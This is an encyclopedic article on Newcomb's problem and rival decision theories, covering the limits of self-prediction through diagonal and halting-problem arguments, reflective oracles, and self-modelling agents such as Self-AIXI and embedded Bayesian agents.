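# Whether a decision theory can be known to others or to oneself: self-prediction, predictors and commitment in transparent agents

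## Decision theories, predictors and what there is to know

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment about an agent that must choose after its choice has been predicted. The physicist William Newcomb invented it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis, *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). The agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor (a party that forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast) examined the agent. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The predictor is nearly always right, the agent knows all of this, and the contents of the boxes can no longer change.

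| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Agents who take one box almost always leave with $1 million, and those who take both almost always leave with $1,000. Yet in either column of the table, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. After the columnist Martin Gardner put the problem to readers of Scientific American, Nozick went through the first 148 letters that tried to solve it and gave a tally in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Eighty-nine readers would take one box and 37 would take both. Five proposed some form of cheating, and 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent. The remaining four argued that the predictor cannot exist, because supposing that it does leads to a contradiction. Those four had noticed that the story assumes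 one party can know what an agent will choose while the agent is still making up its mind.

### What the main decision theories recommend

A decision theory is a rule for which option to choose, given the agent's beliefs and preferences. The rival theories in debates over Newcomb's problem all rank options by expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability, where utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. If one dollar counts as one unit of utility, an even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected utility of 50. The theories differ in which probabilities they use to calculate the sum.

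Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent takes the option, so the choice itself counts as evidence. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is strong evidence of a full box, and its expected utility is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Two-boxing is strong evidence of an empty box, and its expected utility is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. The theory therefore recommends one-boxing, and it does so at any accuracy above 50.05%. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing at 90% accuracy. The usual objection comes from cases without a predictor. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. An evidential agent that would enjoy smoking abstains because smoking would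 be evidence that it has the lesion, even though abstaining does nothing to remove it.

Causal decision theory evaluates an option only by what it would bring about. The opaque box is already full or empty, so the agent assigns the same probability, p, to its being full when evaluating either option. One-boxing is worth p × 1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × 1,000,000 + 1,000, so the theory recommends taking both boxes whatever p is. A causal agent that faces a good predictor expects to leave with only $1,000, and defenders of the theory accept this. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives their reply by analogy in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Passengers in business class are richer than passengers in economy, but flying business class makes nobody rich. On this view, the one-boxers had a million in front of them before they chose, and they deserve no credit for it.

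*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) treats an agent's choice as the output of a mathematical function. The agent asks what would happen if that function returned one answer or the other. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent has in effect computed the same function, much as two calculators arrive at the same sum. When the agent imagines the function returning "both boxes", it also imagines the predictor's model returning that answer and the opaque box being empty. The values are again 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for both, so the agent takes one box. Functional decision theory differs from evidential decision theory in the smoking case. A lesion contains no model of the agent's reasoning, so the functional agent smokes.

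The weak point is the step where the agent supposes that its decision function returns a different output. If the function returns "one box", that is a mathematical truth, so to consider two-boxing the agent must work out what would follow from a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of how to do this. Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that, by the ordinary standards of proof, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so it would be just as correct to conclude that if the theory recommended two-boxing, the second box would hold a million.

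Updateless decision theory originated in Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai pictures the agent as an algorithm with access to its own source code S and to an input X containing all its memories and sensory data. The agent considers what would follow, in every program that contains S or a logical equivalent of it, if S returned one output on X rather than another. It still takes into account the possibilities that X has ruled out. In one of Dai's examples, the agent starts with $100 and someone tosses a coin. On heads, the agent may hand over the $100 and get nothing in return. On tails, it receives $10,000, but only if a predictor judges that it would have paid on heads. With an accurate predictor, an agent that pays ends with $5,050 on average and an agent that refuses ends with $100. The updateless agent pays even after seeing heads, because it follows the plan it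 would have chosen before learning what it now knows. In Newcomb's problem, it takes one box because the forecast depends on what S returns.

Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem after fifty-seven years. According to the *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 39% of 1,071 philosophers favoured taking two boxes and 31% favoured taking one, while among 48 specialists in decision theory the split was 73% to 21%. The two camps are closer on which disposition to cultivate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, causal decision theorists can accept that someone who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box, while still holding that the act of one-boxing is irrational once the boxes are in place. An engineer who wanted an agent to earn well in such problems would have a similar reason to build a one-boxer. The predictor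 rewards agents for what it can tell about them beforehand, so the value of a disposition depends on whether others can detect it.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Forecasts of this kind also matter between two ordinary players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player cooperates or defects without seeing the other's move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* defines the game by the order of its four payoffs. From highest to lowest, these are the temptation to defect alone, the reward for mutual cooperation, the punishment for mutual defection, and the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone. The New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* gives a common set of values for them, 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each cell below lists the row player's points first.

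| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gets a player more points whatever the other player does, 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two players who both act on this argument get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

Suppose the players are psychological twins, who reason in the same way and know it but cannot communicate. A causal agent still defects, since its move has no effect on its twin's. A functional agent cooperates, because it takes the same reasoning to settle both moves and prefers 3 points to 1. An evidential agent's choice depends on how likely it thinks the twin's move is to match its own. If that probability is 80%, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8, so it cooperates.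 Below a probability of 5/7, or about 71%, it defects. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the twins' game is a form of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's move in place of the opaque box.

### Theories, procedures and policies

An agent can conform to a decision theory without calculating anything. For example, a program whose only instruction is "take both boxes" agrees with causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem, but it never computes an expected utility. A decision procedure is the process or program that produces an agent's choices, whatever rule those choices fit. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the formula for evidential decision theory can be read as a constraint on how an agent weighs hypothetical outcomes, as advice on how to construct those hypotheticals, or as an algorithm to carry out step by step. Only the last reading makes the theory a decision procedure.

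A policy assigns a choice to every observation the agent might make. In the original Newcomb's problem, the agent learns nothing about the forecast before choosing, so a policy is a single choice. If both boxes are transparent, the agent sees the second box either full or empty. With two options for each observation, there are four possible policies. A commenter on *Towards a New Decision Theory* imagined a giant lookup table that holds the best output for every input, which is a policy written out in full. Very different programs can have the same policy, and a program's author may have had no theory in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of functional decision theory in which the agent selects a policy rather than a single act, though the two versions agree on the problems in their paper.

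### The text, the rule and the choice

Someone might know any of three things about an agent: the text of its decision procedure, the rule the procedure follows, and the choice it will make in a given case. Knowing one does not necessarily mean knowing the others.

A forecaster can predict a choice correctly without access to the text and with little idea of the rule. Neal discusses a published vignette in which a forecaster called Cassandra asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. Such students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so Cassandra correctly leaves the opaque box empty. But the contestant can draw the same inference about herself and work out before choosing that the box is empty, and Neal argues that she then no longer faces Newcomb's problem. He holds that in a genuine case, nothing the agent knows about itself changes its estimate of the predictor's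 accuracy, given either choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related result, that attempts to reconcile evidential with causal decision theory can fail if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does.

One can infer little about an agent's decision theory from its choice in Newcomb's problem. An agent that takes one box may be evidential, functional or updateless, or it may simply prefer opaque boxes. Telling these apart requires other cases, such as the smoking lesion, in which they would choose differently. An agent's decision theory also doesn't always determine its choice. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an evidential agent that is certain, before it deliberates, that it will take both boxes. It therefore gives one-boxing probability zero, and because its formula assigns no value to such an option, it takes both boxes. If it had been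 certain of one-boxing, it would have taken one. To predict such an agent's choice, one has to know what it already believes it will do.

The program's text looks more complete, since the text and the input together determine a deterministic program's output. But someone still has to work out that output, and running the program on one input reveals only one choice. The rule covers every input, and a program could follow the expected-utility formula everywhere except in one case buried deep in its code. Nozick added more generally, in the statement that Gardner published, that determinism does not guarantee predictability even in principle, because events might follow fixed laws whose results no computation can work out.

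For the agent itself, the text is the easy part. It may seem that no program could contain its own full text, since the copy would need to contain a further copy, and so on without end. A sentence shows the way round this:

Print the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys the instruction writes out the entire sentence again. There is no regress, because the same phrase serves as both the instruction and the quoted material. A program can use the same device. It stores the text of its instructions as a string, and those instructions print the string twice, once as quoted data and once as code. The output is the whole program. Programmers call this a quine. The logician Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 generalizes the device. For any computation on the text of a program,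 there is a program that performs it on its own text. A program can therefore measure its own length, search itself for a given line or give an opponent an exact copy of itself. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use quining to let a program for an agent and a program for the agent's world refer to each other.

An agent can have its own source code without knowing what it will decide. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on Kleene's theorem for this reason, since it lets their agent represent its own decision function before knowing what the function will return. Dai remarks that an agent with source code S cannot settle what to do by answering "Run S", because the question is what S should be. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if an agent does learn its choice in advance, it has difficulty reasoning about what would happen if it acted otherwise.

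The difficulty therefore lies in the rule and the choice, and it raises three questions. Can an agent know what it will choose before it chooses? Can another party know this, perhaps even where the agent cannot? And if others can read or predict an agent's reasoning, can the agent commit in advance, so that it still leaves the $1,000 behind or cooperates when the time comes?

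## Why an agent cannot always predict its own choice, and when it can

*Self-Prediction* (Oldenquist, 1967) describes a man who predicts that he will take the easy way out of a difficulty, as he usually does, and then does the opposite to prove to himself that he can do better. His forecast was reasonable, but he made it early enough to act on it. A self-prediction is an agent's forecast, made before choosing, of what it will choose. Any agent that makes one is in this man's position, because it can still use the forecast when it chooses.

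### The diagonal argument

The argument that some self-predictions must fail has three premises. The agent finishes its forecast before it chooses. Its choice can depend on the forecast, because an agent may draw on anything it has worked out. And the agent can use the forecast to do the opposite. If an agent with two options does this, it defects when it forecasts that it will cooperate and cooperates when it forecasts that it will defect, so it cannot make a true forecast. More time or knowledge would not help, because the argument applies however the agent arrives at its forecast.

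A short program makes the argument exact. Suppose that a programmer has a method, Predict, that takes the text of any program and returns either "cooperate" or "defect". The programmer can then write a program called Contrary:

```
forecast = Predict(the text of this program)
if forecast is "cooperate", defect; otherwise, cooperate
```

Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program use its own text, so Contrary can run Predict on itself. Contrary then defects if Predict returns "cooperate" and cooperates if Predict returns "defect". So either Predict is wrong about Contrary, or it runs forever and Contrary never chooses.

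*Uncomputability and free will* (Nayakar and Srikanth, 2012) gives the argument in its standard form. Let A(S; i) be a predictor's forecast of whether agent S will output 0 or 1 on input i. Let R be an agent that takes the text p of any agent as input and outputs 1 if A(p; p) = 0 and 0 if A(p; p) = 1. If the predictor is right about R, then A(R; p) is the opposite of A(p; p) for every p. When p is R's own text, A(R; R) must be the opposite of itself, which is impossible. The name "diagonal argument" comes from a table with agents down the side and their texts along the top. The diagonal entries are the forecasts for agents that receive their own text, and R outputs the opposite of each.

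Contrary defeats only the prediction method it contains. Another method could predict Contrary correctly by running Predict and reversing the result, but the programmer could then put that method into a new version of Contrary. The argument therefore shows that each method fails on some program, not that a single program defeats them all.

The most obvious method is to run the program, which gives the right answer for every program that eventually chooses. But if Contrary uses this method, it starts by running a copy of itself, which starts by running another copy, and so it never chooses. A method could also return "don't know" in hard cases. If Predict did this for Contrary, it would make no mistake, whatever Contrary then did. But no method can return a forecast for every program and be right about all those that choose.

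Philosophers discussed the idea mainly in connection with free will. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, traces it to papers by Karl Popper (1950), Donald MacKay (1960) and Michael Scriven (1965). Popper argued that prediction has limits even in classical physics, and MacKay wrote on the logic of predicting a free choice. Scriven imagined a person who has the same information as the predictor, repeats the predictor's calculation and then acts against the result. David Lewis and Jane Richardson disputed Scriven's argument the following year.

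### The halting problem

The halting problem is to find a method that determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. The usual proof that there is no such method goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936, and it resembles the argument about Contrary. For any supposed test, one can construct a program that runs forever if the test returns "stops" for that program, and stops if the test returns "runs forever".

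A limit on prediction also follows directly from Turing's result. For any program M and input W, we can write an agent that runs M on W and cooperates as soon as M stops. A general method for predicting whether such agents ever cooperate would also determine whether M stops on W. Nayakar and Srikanth sketch a similar reduction, but it needs repair. Their agent must output 0 if M stops and 1 if it does not, and it would have to solve the halting problem to output the 1.

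The two results have similar proofs, but the failure of self-prediction does not depend on computations that never end. The physicist Seth Lloyd has suggested that people feel free because, if they are like Turing machines, no general technique can tell them whether they will reach a decision at all. Ismael objects that solving the halting problem would change nothing, because a person who could fully simulate their own decision would know the result before acting and could act against it. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, points out that the halting problem concerns an unlimited span of time, whereas the puzzle about prediction concerns an event at a known time. Anyone can find out what a program will do in its first trillion steps by running it for that many steps.

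Adding computing power does not remove the limit either. If programs could consult a device that solved the halting problem for ordinary programs, they could forecast any ordinary program. But they could not always forecast one another, because a version of Contrary could consult the device too.

### The regress of forecasts

Oldenquist gives a different argument, which applies even to people who do not want to prove themselves wrong. Suppose past circumstances C are sufficient to cause a person to make decision D, and the person has unlimited knowledge of the past and of the laws of cause and effect. To know that C will lead to D, the person must also know that nothing will interfere, including the prediction itself. So the person checks, and finds that C together with the prediction would still lead to D. But this finding might also influence the decision, so the person has to check that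 too. Each check adds a possible cause that no earlier check covered, so the person can never finish checking.

An astronomer who predicts a supernova also leaves the prediction out of the data, but the prediction has no effect on the star. An agent's thoughts about what it will probably decide are among the things most likely to influence its decision.

The regress argument's conclusion is weaker than the diagonal argument's but applies to more agents. Contrary's forecast of itself is false, whereas the person in the regress may well make a true forecast but cannot establish from the causes of the choice that it is true. Even this weaker conclusion holds only if the person has to examine the possible influences one at a time. An agent could deal with them all at once if it could show that no thought about its choice would change the choice. This would be hard for a person, but a program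 may be able to do it by inspecting its own code.

Stuart Hampshire, Carl Ginet and David Pears defended another claim, that people can decide what to do only if they don't already know what they will do. On their view, someone who already knows what they will try to do tomorrow has either made the decision or believes that the matter is not up to them, so there is nothing left to decide. If this claim about what it means to decide is right, it rules out foreknowledge of one's own decision from any source, including a reliable tip from someone else. The regress applies only to forecasts that people calculate from causes, but it covers every event that a forecast can influence, such as a revolution or a fall in share prices.

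Oldenquist doubts that supporters of the ignorance claim can say what the person is ignorant of. Deciding to do something does not give anyone knowledge of the future, since they may falter, change their mind or die before they act. Someone who decides seems to learn only what they have decided. A separate question is whether someone who is still deliberating can assign probabilities to their own options. Philosophers call these probabilities option-credences.

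Ginet argued that if decisions had causes, people could in principle foresee their own decisions, and that since they cannot, decisions have no causes. The regress argument counters the first step by giving a reason why someone might be unable to foresee a decision that has causes.

### Why determinism does not help

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position and motion of every particle in a deterministic universe and could calculate the whole future. Ismael has this intelligence predict whether a box will flash red or green. The box flashes red if the prediction "green" is entered, and green if "red" is entered. Ismael calls such a box a counterpredictive device. It is easy to build and entirely deterministic, so Laplace's intelligence should be able to predict the colour. But if it has to enter its prediction into the box, the prediction will be false.

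According to Ismael, the difficulty arises because the prediction is itself one of the causes of the flash. It disappears if someone else makes the entry or if the intelligence keeps its prediction to itself. When the intelligence has to make the entry, it cannot work out the colour without first working out what it will predict, and once it has done that, it has a reason to change the prediction. The past affects the flash only through the prediction, so complete information about everything except the prediction does not settle the colour. Under determinism, the past and the laws still fix the colour, but they do so partly by fixing a false prediction.

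Ismael adds that nothing inside a universe could have the knowledge that Laplace assumed. In Newtonian physics, a list of past events settles what happens next only if one knows that the list is complete, since some further body might always disturb the outcome. In special relativity, events too distant to have affected us yet can contribute to what happens here later. These are good reasons to doubt that Laplace's intelligence could exist, but they are not needed to explain the failure of self-prediction, because Contrary has its own complete text and takes no outside input, yet still has no true forecast of itself.

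Syrakos argues that the puzzle shows very little. In one of his examples, a row of dominoes ends in two slots, either of which can hold a heavy block. A block in the near slot keeps the last domino standing, while a block in the far slot lets it fall. Anyone who knows where the block is can predict the result. Syrakos then adds a rule that the prediction must be announced by placing the block, in the near slot to predict a fall and in the far slot to predict that the domino will stand. No announcement can come true, because the rule requires a combination of block position and result that the laws of this small world exclude.

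The same thing happens in algebra. The equation x − 1 = 0 has the solution x = 1. But suppose that announcing a solution a adds it to the right-hand side, so the equation becomes x − 1 = a. The announcement is correct only if a = x, which gives x − 1 = x, and this has no solution. Syrakos concludes that the puzzle shows only that nobody can predict something while acting to refute the prediction, and that it has no bearing on determinism.

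This is right about determinism, and Ismael would accept much of it. Syrakos places Ismael among those who blame the predictor's limited knowledge, but Ismael's account also relies on the effects of the prediction, much as Syrakos's own does. The reply helps less with an agent that makes choices. The rule about the block comes from outside and is easy to drop, but an agent that forecasts its own conduct in order to plan has a reason to let the forecast affect what it does. It may then find that the other act looks better, whichever one it expects of itself.

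Syrakos also makes a stronger claim, that no computer can predict its own complete state even if it does nothing to falsify the prediction. Suppose that a computer could predict itself at twice the speed of events. After 30 seconds, it would hold a description of its state at 60 seconds, which would contain a description of its state at 120 seconds, and so on. A prediction even a millisecond ahead would contain the computer's entire future. Syrakos holds that a finite memory could not store this and a finite calculation could not produce it, unless the computer is idle. The argument about memory is not decisive, because a short text can determine an endless future, as the text of any deterministic program does. And an agent that wants to know whether it will cooperate needs to predict only that choice, not its complete state.

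### Forecasts that stay true

Doing the opposite of a forecast is only one of four ways a deterministic procedure can respond when there are two options and two possible forecasts.

| Procedure | After forecasting "cooperate" | After forecasting "defect" | True forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates | Cooperates | "Cooperate" |
| Always defect | Defects | Defects | "Defect" |
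| Follow the forecast | Cooperates | Defects | Either |
| Oppose the forecast | Defects | Cooperates | None |

A forecast is a fixed point if it stays true after the agent has taken it into account. Three of the four procedures have at least one fixed point. A program whose only instruction is "defect" can predict its choice by reading its own text. It can then print "I will defect" and defect. This does not lead to a regress of further checks, because the text shows that nothing the program works out about itself will change its choice.

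More complicated agents can sometimes do the same. In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent prefers taking both boxes no matter how likely it thinks the opaque box is to be full, so it can conclude that it will take both. It may then think the opaque box is less likely to be full, but it still prefers both boxes, so its prediction remains true. The diagonal argument limits general methods of self-prediction, but it is compatible with many correct predictions by particular agents.

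The procedure that follows its forecast has the opposite problem to Contrary's, because too many forecasts would be true. Ismael's example is a machine asked, "What answer are you about to display?" Anything it displays will be correct, so it cannot use the facts to choose an answer. Ismael thinks a decision is much like this, in that it is a prediction that makes itself true, and the agent is therefore free to pick the one whose consequences it prefers.

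### Forecasts in the form of probabilities

Ordinary games can also put agents in Contrary's position. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) suppose that both players are deterministic programs that have each other's source code and can work out each other's moves. If the first is going to show heads, the second will foresee this and show tails. But the first will foresee that and show tails as well. No pair of moves is consistent with both players forecasting correctly and playing to win. If each program tries to predict the other by running it, neither ever finishes.

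Game theorists deal with Matching Pennies by letting the players randomize, and the same idea helps with self-prediction. If an agent forecasts that it will cooperate with probability q, and its actual probability of cooperating changes continuously with q, then some forecast must be true. A graph of the actual probability against q, with both running from 0 to 1, has to meet the diagonal line on which the two are equal. For instance, an agent that cooperates with probability 1 − q has a true forecast at q = 1/2.

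Suppose an agent does whichever act its forecast makes less probable. It is certain to cooperate if q is below 1/2 and certain to defect if q is above 1/2. The curve therefore jumps from the top of the graph to the bottom at q = 1/2 and misses the diagonal. It would meet the diagonal if the agent could act at random when q is exactly 1/2.

Fallenstein and colleagues designed reflective oracles to supply this randomness. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of some kind in a single step, even if no program could answer them. A program can send a reflective oracle the text of a machine M and a fraction p, to ask whether the probability that M outputs 1 is greater than p. M may toss coins, and it may query the same oracle. If M is certain to finish with an output of 0 or 1, the rules are as follows:

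- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle returns 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle returns 0.
- If M outputs 1 with probability exactly p, the oracle may return 1 or 0 at random, with any odds.

An oracle is reflective if its answers obey these rules for every query, including queries about machines whose behaviour depends on those same answers.

Let the output 1 stand for cooperating and 0 for defecting. The agent T, which does the less probable act, asks the oracle whether its own probability of cooperating is greater than 1/2 and then does the opposite of what the answer suggests. Write a for the probability that the oracle returns 1. T cooperates when the oracle returns 0, so it cooperates with probability 1 − a. There are three cases:

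- If 1 − a were greater than 1/2, the oracle would have to return 1 every time. Then a would be 1, and T would never cooperate, which contradicts the assumption.
- If 1 − a were less than 1/2, the oracle would have to return 0 every time. Then a would be 0, and T would always cooperate, which is again a contradiction.
- If 1 − a equals 1/2, the oracle may return either answer. It returns each half the time, and T cooperates half the time.

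Only the last case is possible, so the only true forecast is that T will cooperate with probability 1/2. If T asks about a threshold of 0.3 instead, then by the same reasoning the oracle returns 1 with probability 0.7 and T cooperates with probability 0.3.

A program can estimate its own probability of cooperating by asking the oracle about one threshold after another, halving the range of possible values each time. For the original T, the oracle returns 1 at a threshold of 0.4 and 0 at a threshold of 0.6. At exactly 1/2 the answer is random, so the search can get arbitrarily close to the true value but can't establish it exactly. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, explain that this prevents the diagonal argument from being repeated with probabilities in place of acts. To falsify a forecast of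 its exact probability, a program would first have to know that probability.

### Why reflective oracles exist and what they cost

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can obey the rules for every machine at once, even though the machines can query it about one another in endless circles. Their proof considers pairs of infinite tables, in which one table lists the oracle's probability of returning 1 on each query and the other lists each machine's probability of outputting 1. Given any such pair, the oracle's rules and the machines' instructions determine which corrected pairs are acceptable. Where a machine's listed probability equals the threshold in the query, any answer probability from 0 to 1 is acceptable, which closes the gap that the jump left in the graph for T. A generalization of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some pair is one of its own acceptable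 corrections, and that pair describes a reflective oracle.

The proof does not show how to find the oracle, and no program can compute one. If a program could, a version of Contrary could compute the oracle's answer about itself and do the opposite without any randomness. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) show in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a program can still approximate a reflective oracle. Their algorithm numbers all possible queries. At stage k, it tests candidate oracles that cover only the first k queries and whose answer probabilities are multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the machines in those queries for at most k steps, rejects candidates that break the rules, and tries to extend the rest to the next stage. Since a reflective oracle exists, at least one line of candidates survives every stage, and the preliminary answers converge to those of a reflective oracle.

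Leike and colleagues call such an oracle limit-computable. One can stop the algorithm at any time and take its current answer, which is close to the right one if the algorithm has run for long enough, but there is no way to know how long is enough. An agent with a deadline is therefore still subject to the diagonal argument. Whatever stage the algorithm has reached by the deadline, a program could run it to the same stage, read the preliminary answer about itself and do the opposite.

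The randomness also limits what can be learned from the oracle. Leike and colleagues prove that no single machine can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle it might be given, because the rules do not fix the oracle's answers about machines that never finish.

Another drawback is that the forecast can depend on which reflective oracle a machine uses, as well as on programs and rules. Suppose a machine queries its oracle about whether the machine is more likely than not to output 1, and then outputs the answer. One oracle may always return 1, another may always return 0, and a third may toss a fair coin, and all three will be right. Agents that rely on these forecasts to predict one another therefore have to consult the same oracle, and the definition does not explain how agents from different makers would come to share one.

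### Agents that predict themselves

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to construct causal agents that reason about one another without an infinite loop. Each agent has two acts, 0 and 1, with utilities u(0) and u(1) between 0 and 1. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2, which is above 1/2 exactly when act 1 is better. To calculate the utilities, this machine may have to run other agents that are reasoning about the first agent. The agent asks the oracle whether the machine's probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, and takes the act the oracle returns. Agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player would do better by changing only its own. In Matching Pennies, each agent shows heads half the time.

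These agents defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Here act 1 is defecting, and the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are divided by 5 to fit the scale. If the other player cooperates, the machine's probability is (1 − 0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.7. If the other player defects, it is (0.2 − 0 + 1)/2 = 0.6. Both are above 1/2, so the oracle returns 1, even when the other player is an exact copy. The agents get 1 point each, even though they predict each other correctly.

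In these games, the agent knows which programs it is dealing with, but another line of work starts from agents that have to learn. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a theoretical agent that gives some probability to every computable environment and more to the simpler ones. It updates these probabilities from its observations and plans for the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncertain about its environment but not about itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who acts on the game's world without being part of it.

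Catt and colleagues proposed a version called Self-AIXI in 2023. Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, so it has one mixture of hypotheses about how the environment responds to actions and another about which policy it is following. For each available action, it estimates the total reward, assuming that its later actions will come from the second mixture, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. It therefore plans only one step ahead and predicts its own behaviour after that. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to systems that avoid a long search through possible futures by relying on a model of their own habits.

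An agent that learns in this way can come to predict itself only if it gave its actual policy some probability from the start. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth, and it is hard to meet. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma consider only policies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. A player who believes that its opponent has one of these policies does best to follow one of them too. But if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the best policy is no longer among those considered. Adding this new best policy changes the players' beliefs, which changes the best policy again.

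The 2023 work assumed that the agent's policy was among its own hypotheses, but did not construct a set of hypotheses for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues supply such a set, consisting of all the policies that a program can carry out with access to a given reflective oracle. It includes every computable policy, as well as the policy of a Self-AIXI agent whose beliefs about itself range over the whole set. That agent therefore gives positive probability to the policy it is following. This shows that consistent self-prediction is possible for such an agent, although no one could run it. Wyeth and Hutter regard the need for unlimited computation as the main weakness of agents that use reflective oracles, but they also note that the limit-computable oracle gives these agents better prospects of approximation than anyone has demonstrated for AIXI.

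Self-AIXI treats its policy and its environment as independent, so it may learn about its own habits from its actions, but it learns nothing from them about another agent, even a copy of itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. Its "embedded Bayesian agents" have hypotheses about whole universes, each containing the agent, its surroundings and any other agents. Such an agent predicts its own actions along with everything else it will observe, so its action can be evidence about what similar agents will do.

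This changes the result in the Prisoner's Dilemma between twins. An embedded agent that recognizes its opponent as a copy expects it to make the same choice, and so cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues identify this as evidential reasoning, which favours cooperation when the two moves are likely enough to match. Embedded agents can come to expect a match without reading each other's code, because they give more probability to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs.

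Meulemans and colleagues give such agents a grain of truth by proving that a "reflective universal inductor" exists. This alternative to the reflective oracle is a prediction model that can make consistent predictions about universes whose agents use the same model. They also prove that embedded agents with a grain of truth converge to approximately what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best one given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others. Those beliefs are guaranteed to reflect how similar the agents really are only under further conditions. An embedded agent that believed its twin's move was independent of its own would still defect.

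## What a deliberating agent can believe about its own choice

The embedded agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe assign probabilities to their own next actions. Several philosophers deny that a rational agent can do this while it is deciding. On this view, a diner who is choosing between red and white wine cannot assign a probability to ordering either, even though a waiter may think red 70% likely and the diner may have thought so too an hour ago. Isaac Levi (2007), who coined the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction", defends the view in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. The view does not follow from the diagonal argument, which applies only to agents that can act against their forecasts, because it also covers a diner who has no wish to prove anyone wrong.

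### No certainty, no probability, no use

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of the thesis. In the weak version, a deliberating agent gives none of its options a probability of 0 or 1. In the strong version, it gives them no probabilities at all.

A more modest claim is that an option's probability is of no use in deciding whether to take it. White, in *Self-Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, imagines someone who, while deciding whether to get out of bed, judges that they will probably stay there. If they treat this as a reason to get up and it persuades them, the judgement no longer holds and the reason is gone. If they treat it as a reason to stay, they overlook that they could overturn the prediction by getting up. Even opponents of the strong version tend to accept this claim. Liu and Price (2019) point out in *Ramsey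 and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that James Joyce, a well-known critic of Levi, thinks a deliberating agent may ignore its evidence about what it is likely to do.

Most defenders apply the thesis only to the choice the agent is making now, so they allow the diner to have a probability for next week's order. But the strong version also rules out probabilities for other events correlated with the choice. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) describes a man who is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and whose wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Any probability he gave to her worrying would also be his probability of going to Iraq, so on this version he cannot have one. Nor can someone who expects a twin to choose as they do have a probability for the twin's choice.

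### The betting argument

Wolfgang Spohn argued for the strong version in 1977, using the idea that bets measure belief. Suppose a bet pays 200 if it rains, and an agent is equally willing to buy or sell it for 90. The agent's betting rate for rain is 90/200, or 0.45, and on this account that is also the probability the agent assigns to rain.

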